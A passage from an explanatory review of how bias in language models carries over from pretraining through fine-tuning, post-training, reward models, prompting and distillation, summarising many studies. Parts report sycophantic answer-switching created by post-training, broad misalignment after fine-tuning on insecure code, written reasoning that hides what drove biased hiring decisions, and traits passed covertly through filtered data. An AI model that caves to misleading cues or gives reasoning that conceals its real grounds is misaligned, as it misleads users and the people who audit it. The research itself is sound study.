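| None | 0.60 |
| Debias the base model ($b_{\text{pre}} = 0$) | 0.57 |
| Remove the group from the fine-tuning data ($n = 0$) | 0.60 |
| Do both | 0 |

Each change looks useless on its own, but together they remove the association entirely. Real networks are more complicated, but Tokpo and colleagues found something similar in occupation classifiers. None of their upstream methods significantly narrowed the gap in true positive rates by itself, while changing the fine-tuning data did. The gap was smallest when they swapped male and female words in the training text at both stages.

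A network that hasn't seen the word "gay" in pretraining or fine-tuning has no way to learn anything about it, which makes the result for random weights less surprising. The result for the pretrained model matters in practice because a company that fine-tunes a comment filter on thousands of posts about Muslims and none about Sikhs may overwrite the base model's associations with Muslims but leave its associations with Sikhs almost unchanged.

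### Why a bias can survive clean data

A bias learned in pretraining can survive fine-tuning on data that contains no trace of it. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Salman, Jain and colleagues added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the model they pretrained on it learned to associate the square with dogs. They then fine-tuned the model on other image collections that contained no yellow squares. When they added the square to test pictures, the fine-tuned model misclassified more of them than a model pretrained on clean data.

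They explain why with a simple linear classifier. Training on an example $x$ with the correct label $y$, which is 0 or 1, changes the weights $w$ in proportion to

$$\big(\sigma(w \cdot x) - y\big)\,x$$

where $\sigma(w \cdot x)$ is the predicted probability of label 1. If $x$ has a zero for the yellow square, the weight on the square does not change. A weight of 3 before fine-tuning is still 3 afterwards, however many clean examples the classifier sees. Clean data removes the support for a bias, but it provides no evidence against it.

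A deep network does not follow this rule exactly, because changes made for other reasons can disturb the part that detects squares. The planted bias was weaker when the team let every layer change than when they froze all but the last. The main experiments used one small type of network, and several other types resisted the planted bias better when every layer could change.

Salman and colleagues found the same effect with ordinary features. In one experiment, they trained a model to tell old faces from young ones using 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. They then fine-tuned it on women only, half of them old and half young. The model still tended to call men old, even when fine-tuning could change every layer. The fine-tuning data contained no men, so it did not correct the link the model had learned between men and old age.

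The team also tried fine-tuning data that contradicted the planted bias. They put yellow squares at random on pictures of every kind, so that the square no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias if all the layers could change, but not if only the last one could. In that case, the frozen layers still detect squares and mix that information with the other information they pass to the last layer, which may be unable to separate them.

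### When a bias helps on the new task

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) asked which biases survive when fine-tuning can change every layer. They pretrained one image model to tell men from women, which made it extremely sensitive to gender, and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They fine-tuned all four to detect 11 other features of celebrities' faces, using 1,024 pictures for each feature. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in how often the model detected a feature that was not there.

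The gender-trained model ended up more biased than all three other models on 4 of the 11 features: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Exceeding all three is a strict standard, so the count may miss some weaker cases of transfer.

Bias was more likely to transfer if the feature was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, because a model can then reduce its error by continuing to use gender. Transfer was also more likely if gender was easier to detect than the feature itself. Bags under the eyes, for example, are subtle, so a model may rely on gender instead.

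More fine-tuning examples weakened the effect. The starting model stopped mattering after about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Many companies fine-tune because they have little data of their own, and these companies are the most likely to inherit a bias this way.

Wang and Russakovsky then tried to overwrite the bias by changing which pictures they used for fine-tuning. They started with data in which women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and changed only that share, keeping the test data the same. Accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

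| Women's share in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy | Women's false positive rate minus men's |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

At 30%, the bias fell by two-fifths with no loss of accuracy, and at 40% it nearly disappeared with a small loss. When the researchers could not add pictures and instead gave more weight to some of the existing ones, the gap still fell from 0.45 to 0.34 at the equivalent of 30%. The best fine-tuning data was therefore less stereotyped than the pictures the model would be used on.

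They found much the same when the base model had seen too few examples of something. A model pretrained on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from richer countries, recognised only 8.4% of household objects in a more varied collection after fine-tuning on 128 pictures. Starting from a model pretrained on more geographically diverse pictures raised this to 13.1%. Keeping the ImageNet model but increasing the varied pictures from 10% to 20% of the fine-tuning set, which means replacing only about 13 pictures, raised it to 21.7%.

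This seems to conflict with the findings about the yellow squares and the old men, and Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the results differ because Salman's team froze layers. Freezing explains why random squares failed to remove the planted bias, but not why the bias about men survived in the experiment with women's faces, since the result there was the same when every layer could change. A better explanation is that the women's faces gave the model no evidence about men, while Wang and Russakovsky's pictures directly weakened the link between gender and the feature.

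The balanced biographies show that fine-tuning data has to counter the specific cues behind the bias. Including equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies did not change the wording of each biography, and the model had already learned many associations with that wording during pretraining. With the photographs, the researchers could adjust the one correlation they were measuring. Few companies will know which correlation to adjust, and correcting one bias may leave others in place.

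### When debiasing carries over

Steed's team found that debiasing RoBERTa before fine-tuning did little. Yet Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had reported that the benefits of debiasing the same model could carry over to new tasks. Their method works differently. They first fine-tune RoBERTa on one dataset of hateful posts, with a penalty for relying on the names of groups:

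$$\text{loss} + \alpha \sum_{w} \phi(w,x)^2$$

Here $\phi(w,x)$ is how much the prediction for post $x$ changes when the name $w$ is deleted, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The final layer is then replaced, and the model is fine-tuned again on other posts without the penalty.

The table shows how unevenly the finished classifiers treated different groups. The score adds up how far each group's false positive rate is from the overall rate, so lower is better. Gab is a social network and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum.

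| Training before the final fine-tuning | Gab, then more Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| First dataset, no penalty | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| First dataset, with penalty | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |

When both sets of posts came from Gab, the benefit of the penalty clearly survived the second round. When the source changed, most of the improvement came from the extra training. The penalty itself contributed 1.8 points in one direction and 1.4 in the other, which is within the variation between runs.

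Carry-over also failed in some cases. A model debiased on occupations and then trained to interpret pronouns ended up more biased than one trained on pronouns directly (a gap of 9.3 points versus 8.0). The gap would have been 10.5 without the debiasing, but the earlier training on occupations added more bias than the debiasing removed. When Jin and colleagues tried to remove several biases at once, the results depended on which datasets they combined.

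The two studies are easier to reconcile given what each removed. SentDebias erases a direction from the embeddings, and the model can relearn the same association from the fine-tuning data. The penalty trains the model to detect hate speech without relying on group names, which is useful for detecting hate speech elsewhere. Jin and colleagues found that the names had less influence at the start of the second round, and that their influence also grew more slowly during training. Their experiment mostly shows that one round of fine-tuning can affect the next, and it provides less evidence about biases from pretraining.

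### How much the weights change

If fine-tuning overwrites what a model has learned, freezing most of the weights should preserve it. This held for the planted squares, but not always for Jin and colleagues' debiased models. Freezing everything except the final layer lowered the bias score from 12.2 to 7.8 when they went from Stormfront to Gab, but raised it from 6.9 to 8.2 when they went from Gab to Stormfront. In a test on tweets in African American English, which the researchers treated as harmless, the classifier left 65% unflagged, down from 81%.

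They suggest that a frozen model cannot learn the subtler features of the new task, so the new final layer relies on crude ones, such as particular words. Freezing preserves the features a model has learned, but the final layer can still use them in a biased way.

Developers now often use a method between these extremes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves an original weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

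$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. LoRA can still change every layer, but only in a limited number of directions. The older experiments don't make clear whether this preserves more bias than full fine-tuning, and *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025) describes LoRA's effects on fairness as "insufficiently understood".

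Newer work on larger models also suggests that the fine-tuning data matters. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared ways of using language models to make predictions from tables of data about people. Fine-tuning gave significantly fairer results than putting examples in the prompt in 72.2% of comparisons, and correcting the training data for bias before fine-tuning improved the results further. These findings agree with the results from RoBERTa, but they do not show whether fine-tuned models inherit bias, because the researchers did not vary the bias of the base model.

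Many developers now prompt a model instead of fine-tuning a classifier. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), researchers gave almost 392,000 of the same kind of biographies to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and asked for each person's occupation. The results from RoBERTa may not apply to this approach, because there is no fine-tuning data to overwrite the model's associations. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that biases can carry over when developers adapt a model by prompting.

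## Bias after instruction tuning and in prompted applications

A company that only prompts a finished assistant doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't overwrite anything the model has learned. It has to make any corrections through the prompt.

The developer post-trains a model before a company writes a prompt for it, so a prompted application can get a bias from pretraining, post-training or the prompt itself. Researchers disagree about which matters most, partly because they have studied different kinds of bias.

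### Gender bias under prompting

*Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple, 2024) tested Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion) on WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In half the sentences the pronoun could refer to either person, as in "The carpenter phoned the nurse because he was late," while in the rest only one reading makes sense.

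The team measured each model's bias in two ways. They let it continue a text, which is what pretraining teaches, and they asked it a multiple-choice question about whom the pronoun meant, with "Unknown" as an option. For each occupation $o$, the bias is

$$SB(o) = P(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{he}) - P(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{she})$$

If a model picks the carpenter in 80% of the sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she", its bias for carpenters is 50 points. Across occupations, the biases in continued text and in prompted answers correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. The correlation stayed at 0.92 or higher both with prompts to promote gender equality and with prompts for misogyny.

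The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, changed much more:

| Model | Continuing a text | Prompted, no examples | Prompted, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 34.1 | 27.8 | 29.2 |

(Mistral's result without examples is doubtful. All the figures published for that test match those of the smaller Llama to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.)

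In the larger Llama, prompting more than halved the bias, yet the correlation was still 0.94. Even if prompting cut every occupation's bias to a tenth, the correlation would be 1. The high correlations therefore show that the pattern of stereotypes persists, but they don't measure how much of the bias remains.

These results are also weak evidence about pretraining. The models in the main experiment had all been through instruction tuning, so the team was comparing two behaviours of the same post-trained weights. When a neutral prompt contains no examples, the stereotypes must come from those weights, but this doesn't show which stage of training put them there.

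*Bias after Prompting*, a follow-up by the same team, compared true base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The correlation between the two was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. Instruction tuning reduced average bias from 40.9 to 34.1 in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon. These results fit Yahia and colleagues' finding that stereotyped preferences rely on the same activations before and after post-training.

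The follow-up makes no claim about causes, and the biases could have a common cause. They resembled the actual shares of men and women in American jobs, which any large collection of web text reflects. The biases of Mistral's base model might therefore correlate almost as well with those of Falcon's assistant as with those of Mistral's own. The evidence for inheritance would be stronger if the correlation were clearly higher within model families than between them.

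Gender bias may also be unusually stable. On questions from BBQ, the correlation between a model's biases before and after prompting was at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for social class, but as low as 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

### Swapping instruction datasets between base models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, came closer to a causal test. They studied 32 biases, including stereotyping and in-group bias, but nearly all were cognitive biases rather than unfair treatment of groups. In anchoring, for example, a model that has just been asked whether it would allocate more than 74% of a budget may then give a higher figure than it otherwise would. Each bias score compares a model's answers with and without such a nudge, on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means the nudge had no consistent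 effect.

The method, which they call cross-tuning, works as follows:

1. They took two base models, OLMo with 7 billion parameters and T5 with 11 billion, whose developers had published their instruction data. OLMo's dataset is Tulu-2, which consists of conversations, and T5's is Flan, which covers more than a thousand language tasks.
2. They fine-tuned each base model on both datasets, using LoRA and about 350,000 examples.
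3. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, which made twelve models.
4. They listed each model's 32 scores and checked whether the lists were more alike among models with the same base or among models with the same instruction data.

To measure how well a grouping fits, they used the silhouette score. For each model it is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other models in its group and $b$ the average distance to the models in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

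| Grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction dataset | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping the models by base model fitted significantly better than shuffled labels, while grouping them by dataset did not. The base-model grouping had a silhouette score of 0.104, and an algorithm that looked for two groups without labels did no better. That score is still low, and two models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than two models with different bases. When the researchers compared answers scenario by scenario instead of averaging them for each bias, the dataset also had a significant effect, with a silhouette score of 0.034 against 0.066 for the base model.

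The random seed used in fine-tuning also affected bias. With the same base model and data, some biases were near zero under one seed and much larger under another. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on the MMLU exam did. Bias scores averaged over three seeds correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the developers' own fine-tuned versions. A company that measures bias in one fine-tuned model may therefore be partly measuring the effect of its seed.

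Comparing two base models also can't isolate the effect of pretraining text, because T5 and OLMo differ in other ways, such as architecture. LoRA may also have made the base model's influence look larger, since it limits how far fine-tuning can change the weights. Itzhak and colleagues partly addressed that objection by testing versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Those models also grouped by base model.

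The results for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, are harder to explain as simple inheritance. On valid arguments, the OLMo base model scored 0.04 and the T5 base model −0.03, so neither had a noticeable bias. After fine-tuning on their original datasets, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Most of the cross-tuned versions were biased in the same direction as the original fine-tuned version of their base model. Something in each base model apparently determined the direction of the bias, but testing the base model would not have detected it.

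### A bias that appears after post-training

In July 2026, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues found that the tendency to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one suggested by a cue was almost absent from most base models but common after post-training. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, they asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The cue might be a user's remark such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer," an irrelevant fact, a set of wrongly answered examples, or a fake earlier reply in which the model had already chosen C. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly without the cue but changed to the suggested wrong answer with it.

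| Model family | Changed answers, base model | Changed answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

OLMo 2's developers also published checkpoints from between the stages of post-training. The cue changed the base model's answers to 5.3% of the questions it could answer. After the first stage, which trains on sample requests and answers, the share was 57.7%. In this single series of models, most of the change happened during that stage.

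The base models' activations might have reflected the cues even though their answers did not. To check, Gupta and colleagues gave the base model the questions on which the post-trained model had either followed the cue or not, and tried to predict from the base model's activations which group each question belonged to. Because some questions are harder than others, they subtracted how well they could predict this from the same questions without cues. In the four model families other than Qwen, little predictive power remained. It was clearest for the user's suggestion, and there was almost none for the other cues.

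Qwen's base model gave in more often than its post-trained version. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, so the base model may have learned to behave like an assistant before any post-training. Gupta and colleagues proposed this explanation but could not test it. If they are right, pretraining and post-training will become harder to distinguish as more training text comes from other models.

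Following a cue can do harm in an application, even though it is not a social bias. For example, a support assistant might accept a customer's mistaken belief that a fare is refundable. Training an assistant to be helpful may teach it to treat whatever the user says as relevant, and the company's prompt would then have to counteract a tendency that the base model did not have.

These results are compatible with those from cross-tuning, because Gupta and colleagues measured how bias changed from before post-training to after, while Itzhak and colleagues measured differences between finished assistants. Suppose post-training raises a bias from 0 to 0.5 in one base model and from 0 to 0.2 in another, whichever dataset the developer uses. Post-training has created the bias, but the choice of base model accounts for the whole difference between the assistants.

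Later fine-tuning can also change behavior well outside the subject of the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. According to the summary of their work in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this did not happen with secure code, or with insecure code presented as educational.

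### Reward models and their base models

Post-training often relies on a reward model, which scores possible answers according to how much people would like them. Developers usually build the reward model by training a language model on pairs of answers that people have ranked. If the reward model keeps some of that language model's biases, it will pass them on to the assistant it helps to train.

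In theory, this training turns a starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ into an assistant that gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly it counts. Suppose the starting model answers a question with "freedom" 60% of the time and "love" 40%. With equal rewards and $\beta = 1$, the assistant does the same. If the reward model scores "freedom" higher by 0.5, the share rises to about 71%. A leaning shared by both models therefore gets stronger, even if none of the people who ranked the answers had it.

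Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such leanings in ten leading open reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the rewards for words about personal achievement and words about relationships. Models built on Llama ranked achievement words higher than those built on Gemma did, and relationship words lower. The difference was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. Even the Llama models had more relationship words than achievement words among their ten highest-ranked words, on average 3.7 against 2.3. For the Gemma models, the figures were 5 and 0.

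The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma base models gave to these words. To rule out the preference data as the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 ranked pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and the source of the pairs mattered little.

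Training on more data did not always remove the differences. After 100,000 pairs, reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two. Two publicly available reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their developers had used a method designed to preserve the original model's abilities.

The controlled runs are strong evidence that the choice of starting model matters, since nothing else differed between them. But both starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the runs alone don't isolate the effect of pretraining. The link to pretraining rests on the matching word probabilities in the base models. One-word answers are also only distantly related to how an assistant treats people. A preference for "freedom" over "love" is not a prejudice, and nobody has shown that racial or gender bias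 passes through reward models as persistently.

### Dialect prejudice

Post-training can remove a bias where people look for it and leave it elsewhere. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, borrowed a method from linguistics in which listeners judge the same message in two dialects. They gave tweets in African American English and in standard American English to twelve versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In one pair, about waking from a bad dream, the first tweet began "I be so happy" and the second "I am so happy." The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to words such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as descriptions of the writer.

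The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. When the prompt explicitly named African Americans, the newer models gave more positive descriptions than people had in any of those studies. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for writers of African American English and 22.8% for writers of standard English.

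The trials were artificial, since a court would not convict someone based on an irrelevant tweet, such as one about a bad dream. But the comparison is informative because half of the experiments used pairs of texts with the same meaning. Control tests with other dialects and with garbled text showed that a general bias against non-standard English could not fully explain the results.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human preferences, with GPT-3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the models' open descriptions of African Americans improved from 0.22 to 1.05. Their hidden associations with African American English went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI also changed other things between the two models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, but it suggests that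 the prejudice existed before this training and that the training left it unchanged.

Their explanation is that people who rate answers notice open racism, and that common preference datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. The yellow squares planted in Salman and colleagues' image models remained for a similar reason, because clean data gave the models no evidence against them. Larger models also showed less open prejudice but more hidden prejudice, so a company that tests only for open prejudice could conclude that the problem is shrinking.

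Newer models still have dialect prejudice. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven dialects such as Bavarian and Low German. They described one writer who used dialect and one who used standard German, then asked the model to match the writers with adjectives or make decisions about them, such as which should visit a job stall for psychiatrists and which should visit one for farmworkers. All ten models were biased in both tasks. The models even associated dialect speakers with unfriendliness, although Germans usually consider them friendlier.

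Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, Bui and colleagues found more bias when the prompt named the dialect than when it only showed a sample. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found the same for African American English. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rated 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness, and labelling the dialects increased the bias. The results may differ because Hofmann's open test named a race, while the later tests named a way of speaking. Developers have worked hard to stop models from insulting races, and may have paid less attention to dialects.

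Kondapally's team also found considerably more bias when a model rated both tweets together than when it rated each one alone. A CV ranker compares applicants, so a company that checks its ranker by scoring one application at a time could seriously underestimate the bias.

### Instructions against bias

An instruction in the prompt is the cheapest way to reduce bias, and the only one available to many companies, but its results vary widely. On the pronoun task, *Bias after Prompting* reports that asking the smaller Llama for gender equality reduced its average bias only from 27.8 to 25.8. Having the model explain or reconsider its answer slightly increased the bias.

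A more elaborate method, which first asks the question with neutral placeholders and then again with the original words, worked much better. It lowered the bias to 5.7 but also lost some accuracy. It reduced the correlation with the original bias to 0.69, but in the other three models the correlation stayed at 0.88 or above, so those models kept their pattern of stereotypes even if the bias shrank.

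The team also pushed the model in the opposite direction by telling it, for example, that most flutists are men and most drummers are women. That cut the bias to 9.3 and reversed the overall pattern. This method requires knowing every relevant stereotype in advance, and it can easily introduce the reverse stereotype. The bias fell to 15.1 when the prompt included 100 examples that contradicted the stereotypes, chosen to cover the most biased occupations.

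An instruction that works in a test can also fail once the prompt resembles a real one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide whether to interview job applicants whose CVs differed only in signs of race or gender. With short prompts and any of four warnings against discrimination, the bias almost vanished. Karvonen and Marks then kept the warnings but added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from public careers pages. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all had racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. The largest gap across all the tests was 12 points.

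The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing the sentences about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. If the models had simply inherited the prejudices in web text, the gaps would be expected to favour white applicants and men. Post-training therefore seems a more likely source, although only a comparison with the base models could settle the question. Anthropic's 175-billion-parameter model had also begun to favour Black students when Ganguli and colleagues told it to ignore race.

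Asking the models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. A recruiter could not have detected the bias from the models' written reasoning, which never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs where changing the applicant's apparent group had reversed Claude's decision. Removing names doesn't solve the problem either, because the models also favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni group of a historically Black college.

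### Targeted fine-tuning

A company that can fine-tune a model can train it against a particular bias. Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, started with 385 questions that invite prejudice, such as whether men or women are lazier. They reworded each one in six ways, for example by calling it hypothetical or swapping the order of the groups. Depending on the model, the rewordings produced 5% to 26% more biased answers. GPT-4.1 mini answered "Neither" when asked directly whether gay or non-binary people were always unable to afford food, but chose non-binary people when the question was introduced as purely hypothetical.

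The team then fine-tuned the models on original and reworded questions, mixed with ordinary ones to preserve the models' other abilities. The share of safe answers rose from 54.7% to more than 88.9%. Putting examples in the prompt instead gave inconsistent results, and sometimes made a model less likely to reject a biased question.

This is a large improvement, but the training and test questions came from the same templates. They also explicitly ask the model to state a prejudice, so a model can do well by learning to decline. A model that ranks CVs is never asked such a question, and it can't refuse to rank the candidates.

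Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on a task closer to a decision, training it to give the African American English version of a tweet the same ratings it had given the standard version. This narrowed the average gap when the model rated tweets one at a time, but only for some traits. The improvement was inconsistent when the model compared the two versions side by side. As with the classifiers, fine-tuning helped in the cases it covered but carried over only partly to others.

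### Changing activations while the model runs

Karvonen and Marks got their most reliable results by editing the model's activations. They averaged the activations for applicants from two groups, such as Black and white, and took the difference between the averages as the direction $u$ along which the model represents race. While the model read a CV, they replaced each activation $v$ with

$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)\,u$$

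Here $u$ has length 1, $\langle v, u\rangle$ is how far the activation lies along that direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 3 along $u$ and the other averages 1, the edit sets every applicant's value to 2. The model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. They did the same for gender, at every layer and every token.

After the researchers edited four open models, the remaining bias was typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even with the company details and the demand for the top 10%. They had found the directions in short invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real CVs and on the college affiliations. MMLU scores fell by less than half a point in Gemma 2 and Mistral, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two Gemma 3 models.

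SentDebias also removed a direction, but later fine-tuning could restore the association. Karvonen and Marks edit the model while it is making the decision, so there is no later training that could restore it.

Editing is less effective for some other faults. Gupta and colleagues subtracted the direction linked with each misleading cue, choosing a strength that preserved at least 90% of correct answers. This restored the right answer in only 7% to 20% of the cases where the cue had changed it. Editing also requires knowing which bias to look for and having access to the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers can edit its activations, but it can't do this with a closed model such as Claude, to which it only sends prompts.

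## Bias in distilled and compressed models

Many applications run on a model derived from an existing one. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", usually because the student is smaller and cheaper to run. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. A company can also take published weights, train the model further and release it under a new name. Quantized and further-trained models are built from the original's weights, while a distilled model may use only the original's outputs.

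### What a student copies from its teacher

*Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) points out that a student model can do well on a task and still make quite different predictions from its teacher. This matters when a developer has debiased the teacher. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight debiasing methods on four datasets and found that ordinary distillation did not reliably preserve their benefits. In many cases, the student relied on misleading correlations more than its teacher did. Debiasing carried over best when the two models were similar in size, but they seldom are when a company distils a model to save money.

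Distilled models can also show more stereotyping. According to *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped responses to 10.50% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.91% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The rate of toxic responses rose much less, from 17.72% to 20.28%. The stereotypes may not have come from the teacher, because further training of any kind can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

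### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student model can inherit its teacher's biases even after developers remove every biased output from the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A prompt gives the teacher a trait, such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then continues lists of numbers, and the researchers discard any reply that contains anything else. A fresh copy of the same model, fine-tuned on the remaining lists, often becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

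Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for only four animals in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that none of the methods Cloud and colleagues tried could identify the trait from the data alone, including asking a language model to judge the data.

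The effect can be large but fragile. When Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 with 10,000 lists, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in one setting. When they removed the standard opening prompt that the student had seen during fine-tuning, the share was 12.9%. A preference for dolphins did not transfer.

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model, and they offered a mathematical explanation. Suppose both start with the same weights, and giving the teacher its trait changes those weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On an input $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$, where $J(x)$ describes how the output responds to each weight. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

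$$\delta = \eta\, J(x)^{\top} J(x)\, \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J(x)\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The student's change therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about.

For example, suppose a model's output on a list of numbers is $3w_1 + w_2$, and the trait changes the teacher's two weights by 1 and −1. The teacher's output rises by 2, and training the student to copy it changes the student's weights in proportion to 6 and 2. The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the overall change is still partly in the teacher's direction, since 6 × 1 + 2 × (−1) is positive.

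The argument covers only one small step and does not guarantee that the student will move far enough to show the trait. It also fails if the student starts from different weights, because the same change can have an unrelated effect in another network. Cloud and colleagues illustrated this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits and also produce extra, meaningless outputs. A student trained only to copy the extra outputs on random noise gained some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits, provided both started from the same weights.

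Looking for the cause inside language models, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the teacher's prompt mostly acts like a fixed direction added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote numbers, almost none of the trait reached the student. Different models represent the same animal with different directions, which would explain why transfer between them is weak.

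The link between the numbers and the animal seems to be largely accidental. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, which should drown out meaningful links, such as a model that favors cats writing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Transfer instead became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. If the link is accidental, a person reading the data has little chance of spotting it.

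### Transfer between different models

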